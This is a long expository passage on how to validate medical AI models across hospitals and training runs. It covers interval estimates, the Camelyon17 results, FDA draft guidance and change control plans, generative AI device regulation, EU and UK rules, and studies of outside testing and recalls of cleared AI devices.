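A sixth hospital wants to know what AUC to expect. If m is the average over k sites and s is the standard deviation between them, the intervals are

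average over sites: m ± t × s/√k

next site: m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

the same calculation as for the next training run. Here s is 0.065 and t, the multiplier for five sites, is 2.78. The 95% interval for the average is 0.72 to 0.88, while the interval for the next site runs from 0.60 to almost 1. Even this assumes that the five hospitals are like a random sample of the places that might use the model, though hospitals that take part in research are often larger and better equipped than the rest.

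The formula also assumes that every test is large. When some are small, analysts remove the noise within each site to estimate the real variance between sites, τ². The predicted range for the next site is then m ± t × √(τ² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of the average.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicted which hospital patients with COVID-19 would die. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% interval for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration was far less predictable. On average there were 0.65 deaths for every death the model predicted, and the interval for a new group was 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting the model could therefore see anywhere from less than a quarter of the predicted number of deaths to nearly twice that number.

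Some of the variation between sites comes from differences in their patients. In a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop arose because the outside patients were more similar to one another than the development patients were.

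### Crossing runs with sites

All these figures describe one model at many sites. Testing several runs of the same pipeline at every site can show what neither check shows alone. In this invented example, three runs have the same accuracy at the home site and are tested at two outside hospitals, North and South.

| | Home | North | South | Average of North and South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.825 |
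| Run B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.830 |
| Run C | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.835 |

A developer who tests all three runs at only one hospital will ship the run that does worst at the other, which is run A if they test at North and run B if they test at South. A developer who tests only run A at both hospitals will conclude that South is a difficult site, although the three runs average 0.827 there and 0.833 at North.

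The runs have almost equal averages, and so do the hospitals. About 96% of the variation among the six outside scores comes from particular runs doing better or worse at particular hospitals, which statisticians call an interaction. Underspecification would produce this pattern. In the eye example, runs that rely on bleeds would do well at some clinics and runs that rely on deposits would do well at others. A structural failure would instead lower all three runs' scores by a similar amount at the same hospital.

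The table would be convincing only if the tests were large. With 100 patients at each hospital, each score would have a standard error of nearly 0.04, and the whole pattern could be noise. With 500, the standard error would be 0.017, and the gap of 0.07 between runs A and B at South would be hard to explain by chance.

Local fine-tuning makes this comparison harder. When each hospital gets its own version, as with Epic's second sepsis model, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a poor result comes from the hospital or its version.

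Developers with data from several hospitals can combine repeated training runs with outside-site testing before they approach anyone else. They train on all but one hospital, test on the one left out, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. With three seeds each time, five hospitals would take 15 runs. Van Calster and colleagues recommend leaving out each hospital in turn, though not the extra seeds.

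### Ten seeds at two real hospitals

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data from new sources, includes a hospital task called Camelyon17. The task is to detect whether a small patch of a lymph node image contains breast cancer that has spread. The images come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The researchers trained one kind of network from scratch with ten seeds on slides from three of the hospitals, then tested all ten models on slides from the other two. Half the patches contain cancer, so guessing would score 50%.

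| Source of the test patches | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 |

Testing only at the fourth hospital would have given a much better impression of the pipeline than testing only at the fifth. Models trained with some seeds did well at the fifth hospital too, but the researchers could not reliably identify them from the results at the other four.

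Accuracy at the training hospitals also varied a good deal, so this table alone doesn't show that models with equal held-out scores behave differently elsewhere, but other experiments on the same images do. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at an unseen one, though those models differed in architecture as well as seed. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and retrained only the last layer of ten networks pretrained with different seeds. Accuracy at the training hospitals was similar for all ten, but outside accuracy depended on the pretraining seed. The seed for the last layer made little difference.

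Teney and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer for longer tended to raise accuracy slightly at the training hospitals but lower it outside them. A developer who chose the version that scored best at the training hospitals would often have chosen a worse one for the new hospital.

When the WILDS researchers moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data, mean accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the poor results there did not arise because the slides were too difficult. This supports the claim by Youssef and colleagues that a little local data can help a lot. But the local data did not make the runs more alike, since the standard deviation across seeds was 9.8 points with the extra slide and 6.3 without it.

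Camelyon17 is also an extreme case. The WILDS researchers found that, excluding two datasets scored on small subgroups, results varied between runs about as much on familiar data as on new data. They report average standard deviations of 2.0 points on familiar data and 2.6 on new data, though the figures in their results table average about 2.1 and 2.2. They suggest that training on data from several sources may have reduced the problem. Most of these estimates are rough because they rest on only a few runs, but they are a reason not to expect wide variation at every outside site.

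### Real sites and constructed tests

Testers can make a constructed test set such as ImageNet-C as large or severe as they like, but it covers only the changes somebody thought of. Testing at a real hospital can reveal a problem nobody expected.

Camelyon17 falls between the two. The slides are real, but the researchers balanced the patches so that half contain cancer, and they chose the fifth hospital for the final test because its images looked the most different. They also selected datasets for WILDS that showed large drops. The 23-point fall therefore doesn't show what a typical hospital should expect. The fifth hospital's 85,054 patches are also a smaller sample than they seem, because they are overlapping pieces of ten slides.

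The two kinds of test work well together. Earlier research traced most of the variation between hospitals in similar images to how laboratories stain the tissue. A developer can therefore recolour slides from the training hospitals, test every new run on them with little extra work, and save the outside hospitals for the final check.

### When an outside site stops being outside

No model in the main Camelyon17 experiment trained on images from the fourth hospital, but the hospital was still part of development because the researchers used the models' scores on those images to choose the training settings and decide when to stop each run. They say this partly explains why accuracy was higher and varied less between seeds there than at the fifth hospital.

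The same thing happens when a developer tests one version after another at an outside hospital and ships the best. Suppose ten versions all have a true sensitivity of 80%, and the hospital has 60 patients with the disease. If the errors in the ten estimates were independent, the best version would appear to have a sensitivity of about 88%. In practice the versions would miss many of the same patients, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but more rounds of testing would increase it. The developer might also choose a version for features that help only at that hospital, and a larger test there would not reveal this.

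In the invented example, if developers chose run C because it did reasonably well at both North and South, those results could no longer give a fair estimate of its performance elsewhere. They would need to test it at a third hospital. Recurring local validation has a similar weakness if the developers fine-tune a model on data from the silent period and then score it on the same patients. The hospital has to test the fine-tuned model on later patients, and even then the result applies only to that hospital.

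Developers can avoid the problem by withholding at least one site's results from everyone who can still change the model. They should also record how many versions each site has tested and which decisions its scores influenced.

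## What do medical regulators ask for?

Before a company can sell most diagnostic software in the United States, it has to convince the FDA that the product is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes the evidence the agency would like to see when the product uses machine learning. The agency describes in some detail the tests it wants at outside sites, but it does not ask companies to train a model more than once.

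The document is draft guidance and is not legally binding. "Should" in it means that the FDA recommends something, and a company may take another route if it still meets the statute. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put finishing the guidance on the B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made it a top priority on 1 October 2026 for the next twelve months. It was still a draft then, 21 months after publication.

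### Test data from other sites

The FDA says test data should generally come from sites that supplied no data for development. The company should identify each site and explain why the data amount to a robust external validation. The agency generally considers a single site inadequate for judging whether the data represent the intended patients, though it can be a useful start. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems "may be appropriate", and that they could include different kinds of practice, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital.

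The FDA prefers testing at US sites because patients, disease rates and medical practice differ between countries. It thinks AI devices may be more sensitive than other devices to quirks in the data, so they may need a higher share of US test data. A company that has tested only abroad would have to explain how its patients and their care compare with those in the United States.

Testing at three sites is clearly better than testing at one, but it gives little information about how a model will perform at a fourth. Suppose a model has AUCs of 0.88, 0.85 and 0.82 in three large tests, each at a different site. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation between sites is 0.03. The multiplier for three sites is 4.30, so the 95% interval for the AUC at the next site is 0.85 ± 4.30 × 0.03 × √(1 + 1/3), or 0.70 to 1.00. Testing at three sites would probably expose a model that fails at most hospitals.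 It could easily miss a model that fails at 20% of hospitals, because three randomly chosen sites would include none of those hospitals about half the time.

The FDA also warns about misleading clues in the images, such as a ruler that appears in photographs of melanomas. If the test data contain the same clue, the model's mistakes will be hard to find. As with the ink marks around moles, testing at more sites helps only if the clue is missing at some of them.

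### Protecting the test from the developers

The FDA asks companies to describe how they keep test data away from the people developing the model. It also asks them to write the study protocol and statistical plan, including the criteria for success, before the study begins, and to justify any test they repeat. The aim is to stop developers from adjusting a model until it does well on the test patients.

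The success criterion should usually apply to the confidence interval, not just the score. Suppose the goal is a sensitivity of 80%, and a model detects 51 of 60 patients with the disease. Its sensitivity is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 92%, so it hasn't met the goal. If it detected 255 of 300, its sensitivity would still be 85%, but it would meet the goal because the lower limit would be just above 80%.

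Several images from one patient provide less information than the same number of images from different patients. If a study has three photographs from each of 200 people, and the correlation between the model's results on any two photographs of the same person is 0.5, the 600 photographs provide about as much information as photographs of 300 different people. Ignoring this correlation would make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of about 1.4.

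Test results can mislead when software rejects poor images before they reach the model. The FDA gives the example of two phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model, where app A rejects more photographs than app B. Suppose each app receives photographs of 100 people with the disease. App A rejects 20 and detects the disease in 76 of the remaining 80, a sensitivity of 95%. App B rejects five and detects it in 85 of the remaining 95, a sensitivity of 89%. App A has the higher sensitivity even though it found fewer patients. The FDA recommends also calculating the result as if the model had got every rejected case wrong, which gives 76% for app A and 85% for app B.

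The FDA also wants results for subgroups, which should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease features, clinical site and equipment, such as camera brand. These results would show the FDA a difference in performance between familiar and unfamiliar retinal cameras, if the test included both. But a subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically conclusive result only if the company makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers", so a reassuring result in a small subgroup may mean only that the test could not have detected a problem.

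The FDA asks companies to describe any differences between the tested and released versions of a model and to assess how these might affect safety and effectiveness. This is looser than requiring a company to release the same model it tested. A company that retrained its model with a new seed after the test could describe the change by saying that the data, settings and held-out accuracy were the same. That description would also have fitted the ten retinopathy models, which did not all behave alike on a new camera.

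### Repeatability without retraining

The draft's chapter on validation calls for an evaluation of "repeatability and reproducibility" where feasible. Its appendix on performance validation defines both terms as agreement between measurements, not between training runs. Repeatability is how closely measurements agree when the same operator uses the same device on the same patient several times. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when something specified in advance changes, such as the operator or the device.

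Suppose a nurse photographs one mole five times, and a phone app gives risk scores of 0.42, 0.47, 0.51, 0.45 and 0.55. The mean is 0.48, the standard deviation is 0.051, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) is 11%. If the app refers patients at a score of 0.50, two of the five photographs would lead to a referral. But all five scores come from one set of weights, and a model trained with another seed might score all five photographs above 0.50, or all five below it.

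The FDA does not expect every company to do even this study. Repeating an X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, and a monitor that tracks changing blood pressure can't measure the same moment twice.

The agency does not ask for repeated training runs in the draft's chapters on data, model development and validation. In the chapter on model development, it asks companies to describe the architecture, the optimiser, the training settings and how the error fell during training. They are also asked to describe any ensemble, a device that combines several trained models. The agency does not ask how many runs the company made, how it chose the one it submitted or how much the others differed.

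In its draft, the FDA asks for a description detailed enough for a competent practitioner to produce "an equivalent model", but it does not define "equivalent". A good description will often be enough to produce a model with about the same held-out score. If "equivalent" means that the model treats patients the same way, the FDA is assuming more about training than the evidence supports, because even a complete description of an underspecified pipeline can't guarantee that. A practitioner who had the trained weights could copy the model exactly, but would then not need the rest of the description.

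There is a reasonable case for leaving repeated training out, because the FDA decides about one particular model, and direct tests of that model are the best evidence about it. Repeated runs would also make every submission more expensive, and the FDA would have to decide how much variation between runs is too much.

The case for asking for repeated training runs is strongest when training is cheap and the company plans to retrain. Fine-tuning ten copies of an image classifier costs little compared with a clinical study at three hospitals. The spread in the copies' results would help the FDA judge untested cases and later versions. Reporting how many runs the company made and how it selected one would take almost no effort. Companies can already offer this evidence, and an FDA programme lets them discuss their testing plans with the agency before they submit.

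### Approving changes in advance

A significant change to a medical device normally needs a new submission, which is awkward for software whose makers expect to improve it every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes before the company makes them. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a note by the law firm Covington, dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

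The FDA's final guidance on plans for changing AI devices (August 2025 version) recommends that a company describe the changes it intends to make, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers new data collection, retraining, performance tests and how the update will reach users. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A company that departs from the plan will generally need a new submission.

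For example, a maker of eye-screening software might plan to support a new camera. In its protocol, the company could commit to retraining the model with 5,000 photographs from that camera and then testing it on photographs the developers have never seen, from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The new version would need a sensitivity above 85% on the new camera and could lose no more than two percentage points on the old ones. If it passed, the company could release it without going back to the FDA; otherwise, the old version would stay in use.

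Each retrained version therefore gets its own test, which is appropriate because a pipeline may produce a different model every time. However, the plan only protects against problems that its tests can detect. If the maker of the eye-screening software checked sensitivity and AUC but not calibration, a new version could pass and still give clinics misleading risk estimates.

A company could also retrain with new seeds until one version passes. Suppose ten versions all have a true sensitivity exactly at the goal, and the test wrongly passes such a version 2.5% of the time. If the company tests each version on different patients, there is a 22% chance that at least one passes. The chance is lower if it tests them all on the same patients, but it still rises with every attempt. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test patients for each one.

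Repeated runs would also help the company tell whether an improvement came from the new photographs or only from the new seed.

### Devices that generate text

A model that grades retinas has one kind of input and a few possible outputs, whereas a chatbot that advises patients can receive almost any question and answer it in countless ways. A fixed set of test cases therefore covers only a small part of what the chatbot might do. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, offers ideas for evaluating such products and invites comments. The agency says the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and does not consider whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes.

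The FDA is considering whether to evaluate AI devices for competence, much as medical boards evaluate doctors, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Boards examine a doctor's knowledge and reasoning without testing every case the doctor might meet, supervisors watch the doctor work, and checks continue afterwards. For a device, the equivalents would be benchmarking, clinical confirmation and monitoring after sale.

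How much evidence a company needs would depend on what the device does and what happens if it is wrong. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice about cream for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care carries a lot, even though both are only information. Among actions a device takes without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A firm recommendation would still count as firm if the device also told the user to talk to a doctor.

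Benchmarking means testing the product on many prepared cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten things to test, including recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for people with different dialects. One of the ten covers robustness, reliability and reproducibility, which testers would check by running the product repeatedly on the same case, rephrasing the question, changing the order of the information and trying long conversations.

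These repeated runs, like the repeated photographs of a mole, all test a single model. The FDA wants to evaluate the finished product as the company intends to deploy it, so the weights stay fixed while the answers vary. The results would show whether a patient who asks twice gets the same advice, but not whether a model from another training run would give different advice.

Underspecification also weakens the comparison with doctors. An exam works because someone who answers a sample of questions well usually has knowledge that carries over to other questions. This may not be true of models. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT scored almost equally on the standard test but very differently on some unfamiliar sentences. The FDA recognises related problems with public benchmarks: a model may have seen the questions in training, many models may already score near the top, and the questions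 may not resemble real patients.

Clinical confirmation would partly answer this objection. Innolitics lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure:

1. Run the device on inputs from past patients.
2. Run it alongside current care but hide its outputs from the staff, which is the silent mode that some researchers want every hospital to use.
3. Have it deal with actors trained to play patients.
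4. Have doctors judge its work on real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the last of these. The first two are the easiest to repeat at several hospitals, so they most resemble the outside-site tests in the 2025 draft. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of doctors or with a typical doctor. It asks for advice on how many cases such a study would need.

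In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are close to what device makers already call verification and validation. Her more serious criticism is that the FDA does not explain how a company should write requirements for a product whose answers vary. Without requirements, a company has no basis for setting a pass mark. Covington's note also points out that the FDA does not say how much testing each level of risk would require.

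### Foundation models inside devices

Many of these products use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained by another company. The device maker can test its finished product but knows little about how the model was developed and can't repeat the training. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information with the agency in confidence. Device makers could then refer to the file, with permission, in their own submissions. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to show its product is safe and effective.

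According to Innolitics, the information from model developers could include the architecture, the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, benchmark results for subgroups and a promise to announce updates. This would help a device maker decide what to test, but it would not show how much the model's medical behaviour depends on its training run. Developers could add what they know about this from smaller models or repeated fine-tuning, but the FDA acknowledges that they have little incentive to disclose anything.

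Updates are a more immediate problem. If the developer of the underlying model replaces it with a new version, the device changes even though its maker has done nothing. The FDA asks how device makers could detect this and respond, for example through contracts or technical controls. Repeating the original benchmarks on the updated product is a sensible option, but an update to a foundation model can change far more than retraining with a new seed does, so benchmarks designed around the old version's weaknesses may miss those of the new one.

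### Less certainty before sale

The most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks, have doctors review samples of real conversations and watch for gradual changes in performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, strongly supports the exchange and has lobbied the FDA for it since 2024. It argues that a study before sale examines one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Despite Innolitics's interest in the outcome, the argument has some force, because the outside sites that matter most are the ones where people will use the device, and many of them can be tested only after sale. But monitoring finds a failure only after patients have encountered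 it, and only if someone notices that the advice was wrong. If a chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home, the company may never learn what happened, so the exchange is harder to defend for such a chatbot than for the poison ivy cream.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. The agency has said before that evidence collected after a device is sold could fill gaps, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on that. She thinks the proposed testing before sale fits existing procedures, while some of the monitoring may need new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the whole approach would almost certainly need new legislation. Lenz's distinction seems more useful, since the FDA already reviews test results and clinical studies for other devices.

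The FDA received more than 500 comments offering widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory staff. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by how independently a device operates and by the consequences of its errors, but asks the FDA to refine the scheme and to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a medical device. The Chamber warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay useful products or discourage investment.

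In August, Covington thought formal policy might be months or years away, because the FDA had taken several years to get from its first discussion paper on AI devices, in 2019, to its main guidance. Taylor has since reported that the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 include drafting guidance on generative AI. A draft would still not be binding, as the history of the 2025 document shows.

The FDA is meanwhile handling generative AI devices case by case. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* names two systems that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. In 2026, both received a designation that speeds up development and review but does not permit their sale.

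### International principles, the EU and the UK

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, issued its own version in January 2025. The principles call for test data that are independent of the training data, and they list patients, equipment and sites shared between the two as possible sources of dependence. They also call for tests under clinically relevant conditions and controls on the risks of retraining after deployment. They are short statements of good practice that do not set a minimum number of sites or call for repeated training runs.

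In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence, and independent organisations called notified bodies check it for all but the lowest-risk products. Software must be designed for "repeatability, reliability and performance", which concerns how the finished product works. The regulation does not specify how many outside sites an AI device must be tested at.

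The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, and take account of the geographical and practical setting where people will use the system. This gives a manufacturer a good reason to test in several countries, though the article does not specify how. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. A regulator could reasonably use the consistency requirement to ask for evidence that retrained versions behave alike, but the article does not mention repeated training.

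An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. Similar to the American change control plans, the Act allows a system that keeps learning after sale to change without a new assessment if the provider specified those changes at the first one.

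Great Britain still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate current machine learning and contain no specific rules on testing AI models at outside sites or retraining them. The British regulator, the MHRA, has worked with the FDA and Health Canada on Good Machine Learning Practice and on principles for change control plans, so its expectations are closer to the FDA's than one might expect from the age of the law.

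Journals have their own checklist, TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline with 27 main items for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. Authors who follow it report where the development and test data came from, how the two differ, and how well the model performs, with confidence intervals and results for important subgroups. They also report any analysis of how performance varies between hospitals or countries. They describe how they built the model, but no item requires results from several seeds. Because TRIPOD+AI sets standards only for reporting, not for the research itself, a study with one small outside site can follow it completely, as long as the authors report the site and its size.

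## How much outside testing have cleared medical devices had?

The FDA publishes a short summary of the evidence for most AI devices it authorises, so outsiders can count how many companies report testing at more than one hospital. A Stanford team did this in 2021 for all 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that companies listed more than one test site for 37 devices, listed a single site for four, and gave no number for the other 89. Eight of the 37 had been tested at two sites, which leaves 29 devices (22% of the 130) with the three or more sites that the FDA's 2025 draft suggests.

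Companies had tested 126 of the 130 devices only retrospectively, on data collected earlier. The other four had a prospective study, which collects and evaluates data while the device is in use. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study.

The tests were also small, with a median sample of 300 among the devices for which companies gave a figure. If 300 patients come equally from three hospitals and one in five has the disease, each hospital contributes 20 cases. If the model finds 16 of the 20 at one hospital, its measured sensitivity there is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%, so the test could easily miss a serious problem at that hospital.

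### The pneumothorax experiment

To see what single-site testing might miss, Wu and colleagues trained three models to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. Each model learned from patients at a different site, either the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland, Stanford, or Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. They tested each model at all three sites, and accuracy fell substantially when a model was tested on patients from a different hospital than the one it was trained on.

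The difference in AUC between white and Black patients also depended on where the model was trained. Among the Boston patients, it was 0.024 for the model trained in Boston, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the two models trained elsewhere. A developer who tested those two models only on patients from the hospitals where they were trained would not have seen these larger gaps.

Wu and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in patient demographics, but the hospitals also differ in equipment and other ways. Shortcuts are another possible cause. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, note that in one widely used public image collection, 80% of the patients with pneumothorax already had a chest tube to treat it. A model can score well on such images by detecting the tube, then miss the untreated patients who need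 the diagnosis. Wu and colleagues also trained only one model on each hospital's data, so part of the difference between a gap of 0.024 and one of 0.043 could come from the random seed.

### A language model reads the summaries

By July 2025 the FDA's list had grown to 1,247 devices, too many for most research teams to review by hand. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead. Their program extracted the text of each summary, and the model answered a fixed list of questions about it, guided by definitions and worked examples. One question was how many sites the company had used to assess the device, with two or more counted as multi-site.

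The researchers compared the model's answers with the Stanford team's for the same 130 devices. The answers matched on the exact number of sites for 82% of devices, and on whether there was more than one for 86%. The model tended to overcount. It classed as multi-site 90% of the devices that the Stanford team had, but also 15% of the others, which would give about 47 multi-site devices instead of 37. On 78 further summaries, its answers matched those of human readers 82% of the time on the number of sites and 90% on whether there was more than one. The human readers agreed with each other 91% of the time, so the model was not much less consistent than they were.

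Across 1,227 summaries from 1995 to 2025, the share that mentioned multi-site testing rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share that mentioned prospective testing stayed at around 10%. If the model's error rates were the same throughout, its mistakes can't explain the rise, because correcting for them would lower 20% to about 7% and 50% to about 47%, making the increase larger.

The increase is encouraging, but the model counted all the sites a company used for testing, whether or not those sites had also supplied training data. A company that pools images from five hospitals and holds out a random tenth for testing can report a five-site test, even though it used no outside sites. Some of the rise may also reflect fuller reporting, because companies that tested at several sites in 2016 may not have mentioned it.

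### What the public can't see

A full submission to the FDA often runs to hundreds of pages, while the public summaries average 11, so the regulator may have seen evidence that isn't public. In the Stanford data, only four devices are known to have been tested at a single site, and 89 have no reported number of sites. The true share tested at several sites could be anywhere from 28%, if none of those 89 were, to 97%, if all of them were.

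The same problem affects counts of clinical studies. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there was none for 218 and did not say for 180. Of the 505 studies, companies described 53 as prospective, including 12 randomised trials, and gave no design for 259. The share of all devices tested prospectively could therefore be anywhere from 6%, if none of the devices with missing information were tested this way, to 54%, if all of them were.

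The figures also depend on definitions. According to Medical Xpress (2024), one team classed 148 of 521 authorised devices (28%) as prospectively validated. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* found prospective data for only three of 45 products for detection, diagnosis and triage. These figures don't measure the share of AI devices with good evidence, but they do show that a hospital often can't find out from public documents where a product was tested, and unpublished evidence is of little use to a buyer.

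### Do the devices help patients?

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device authorised up to 5 December 2025. They followed links from FDA pages to the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve had posted results, and twelve had led to a peer-reviewed paper. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for a health outcome. Only three used an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function.

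Those figures are best treated as minimums. The search would miss a registered trial that the FDA's page did not link to, and the count of three leaves out trials that recorded deaths only as a secondary measure. The paper describes the trials as prospective, but its table lists four of the 34 as retrospective. Its title is therefore more definite than its method allows. However, even several times as many trials would cover only a tiny share of the devices.

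Whether a device helps patients and whether it works at outside sites are separate questions. A model could detect a disease accurately at twenty outside hospitals without helping anyone, if doctors there already catch the same cases. A randomised trial at one hospital could show that a device saves lives there, but not how well it performs elsewhere.

*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 23,314 adults from the general population in which AI software measured fatty plaque in the heart's arteries from CT scans, and the plaque volume predicted heart attacks and coronary deaths. But Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues found no randomised trial with results on whether using AI plaque analysis reduces either, and the one relevant trial they identified was still recruiting patients. They also cite three small comparisons in which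 different systems gave systematically different measurements for the same patients, so good results for one product don't necessarily apply to another.

Some devices don't need an outcome trial. In one comparison that Qin and colleagues cite, experts took an average of 25.7 minutes to measure a patient's plaque by hand, while a deep-learning system took 5.7 seconds and its measurements were in excellent agreement with theirs. Saving that time is a benefit if the measurements are as good at other hospitals, which an outside-site test can check. The case for an outcome trial is stronger when a company claims that its device improves treatment.

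### Are poorly validated devices recalled more often?

If limited validation lets faulty devices through, those devices should have more problems after sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. Diagnostic or measurement errors were involved in 109 of the recalls.

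Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). At that ratio, if companies recalled 4% of validated devices, they would recall about 10% of the others. The analysis adjusted for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period, but not for whether a device included hardware.

Hardware matters a good deal. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied.

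| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Company did not say | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Without adjustment, devices with no clinical study were recalled three times as often as those with one. Ren and colleagues then adjusted for hardware and many other features. For a typical radiology system with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. When a company had not said whether it did a study, the recall rate at any given time was an estimated 1.39 times as high, but the 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52 means there may be no difference. Devices with hardware had an estimated recall rate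 4.45 times that of devices without it (95% interval 1.92 to 10.66).

This model may understate the link because it also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after sale. If poor validation leads to problems that then lead to recalls, adjusting for those problems removes part of validation's effect.

Li and colleagues looked at reports of malfunctions and injuries instead of recalls. Devices whose summaries included clinical testing had first reports at 0.43 times the rate of other devices (0.24 to 0.75). The researchers call this analysis exploratory because many incidents go unreported and the reports vary in quality.

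The three studies agree, but they are not independent because they draw on largely the same list of devices. The link between missing validation and later problems is plausible but weak, and hardware may explain much of it. None of the studies tested whether devices evaluated at more hospitals had fewer recalls. Recalls are also a poor way to detect the failures that outside-site testing is meant to find. If a model misses more cases at one hospital than at others, nobody will recall it for that reason unless someone at that hospital measures its performance.

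### Why practice lags behind guidance

This is partly because most of the devices in these counts were already on the market when the FDA published its draft advice on outside sites in January 2025. The counts therefore can't show how many companies have followed the advice since.

In addition, the usual route to market does not require clinical testing. Of the 903 devices in the study by Windecker and colleagues, 877 (97%) came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate. The predicate may have had little testing itself, and FDA rules allow it to be a device that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

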